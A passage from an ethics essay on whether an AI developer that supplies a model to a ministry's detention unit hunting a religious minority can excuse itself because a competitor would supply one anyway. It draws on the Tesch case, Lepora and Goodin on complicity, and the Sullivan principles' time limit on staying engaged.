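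### Deciding, blaming and staying on

The availability of another supplier matters mainly when deciding whether to supply. It can reduce the number of people a refusal would spare, which weakens one reason to refuse and occasionally turns it into a reason to supply. Williams's argument also concerns this decision, but it gives the developer and its engineers a reason to refuse that holds even if refusing would spare no one.

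The defence does not remove blame. Suppose two developers want the contract, and either would take it if the other declined. The winner can truthfully say that its refusal would have saved nobody. If that excused it, no supplier would be to blame for helping the unit find 480 people, simply because two companies were willing instead of one. Tesch's lawyers made much the same argument about the SS, and the court still convicted him.

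The defence can still reduce blame a little. Lepora and Goodin give less weight to help that the wrongdoer was unlikely to need, and a developer that honestly believed a crueller tool would replace its own is less to blame than one that thought only of the fee. It would be evidence of honesty if the developer had checked, before signing, which other models could read the minority's language and how soon the ministry could use them. An executive who first mentions competitors after a journalist calls is probably making an excuse rather than explaining why the company signed.

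Engagement mostly applies to a developer that already supplies the ministry, and it needs a time limit. In 1985 Sullivan gave South Africa two years to end apartheid, and in 1987 he called on American companies to leave. Two years may have been defensible for firms that made cars and toothpaste. But a developer that kept supplying the detention unit for two years would help it find 480 believers, at a rate of 20 a month.
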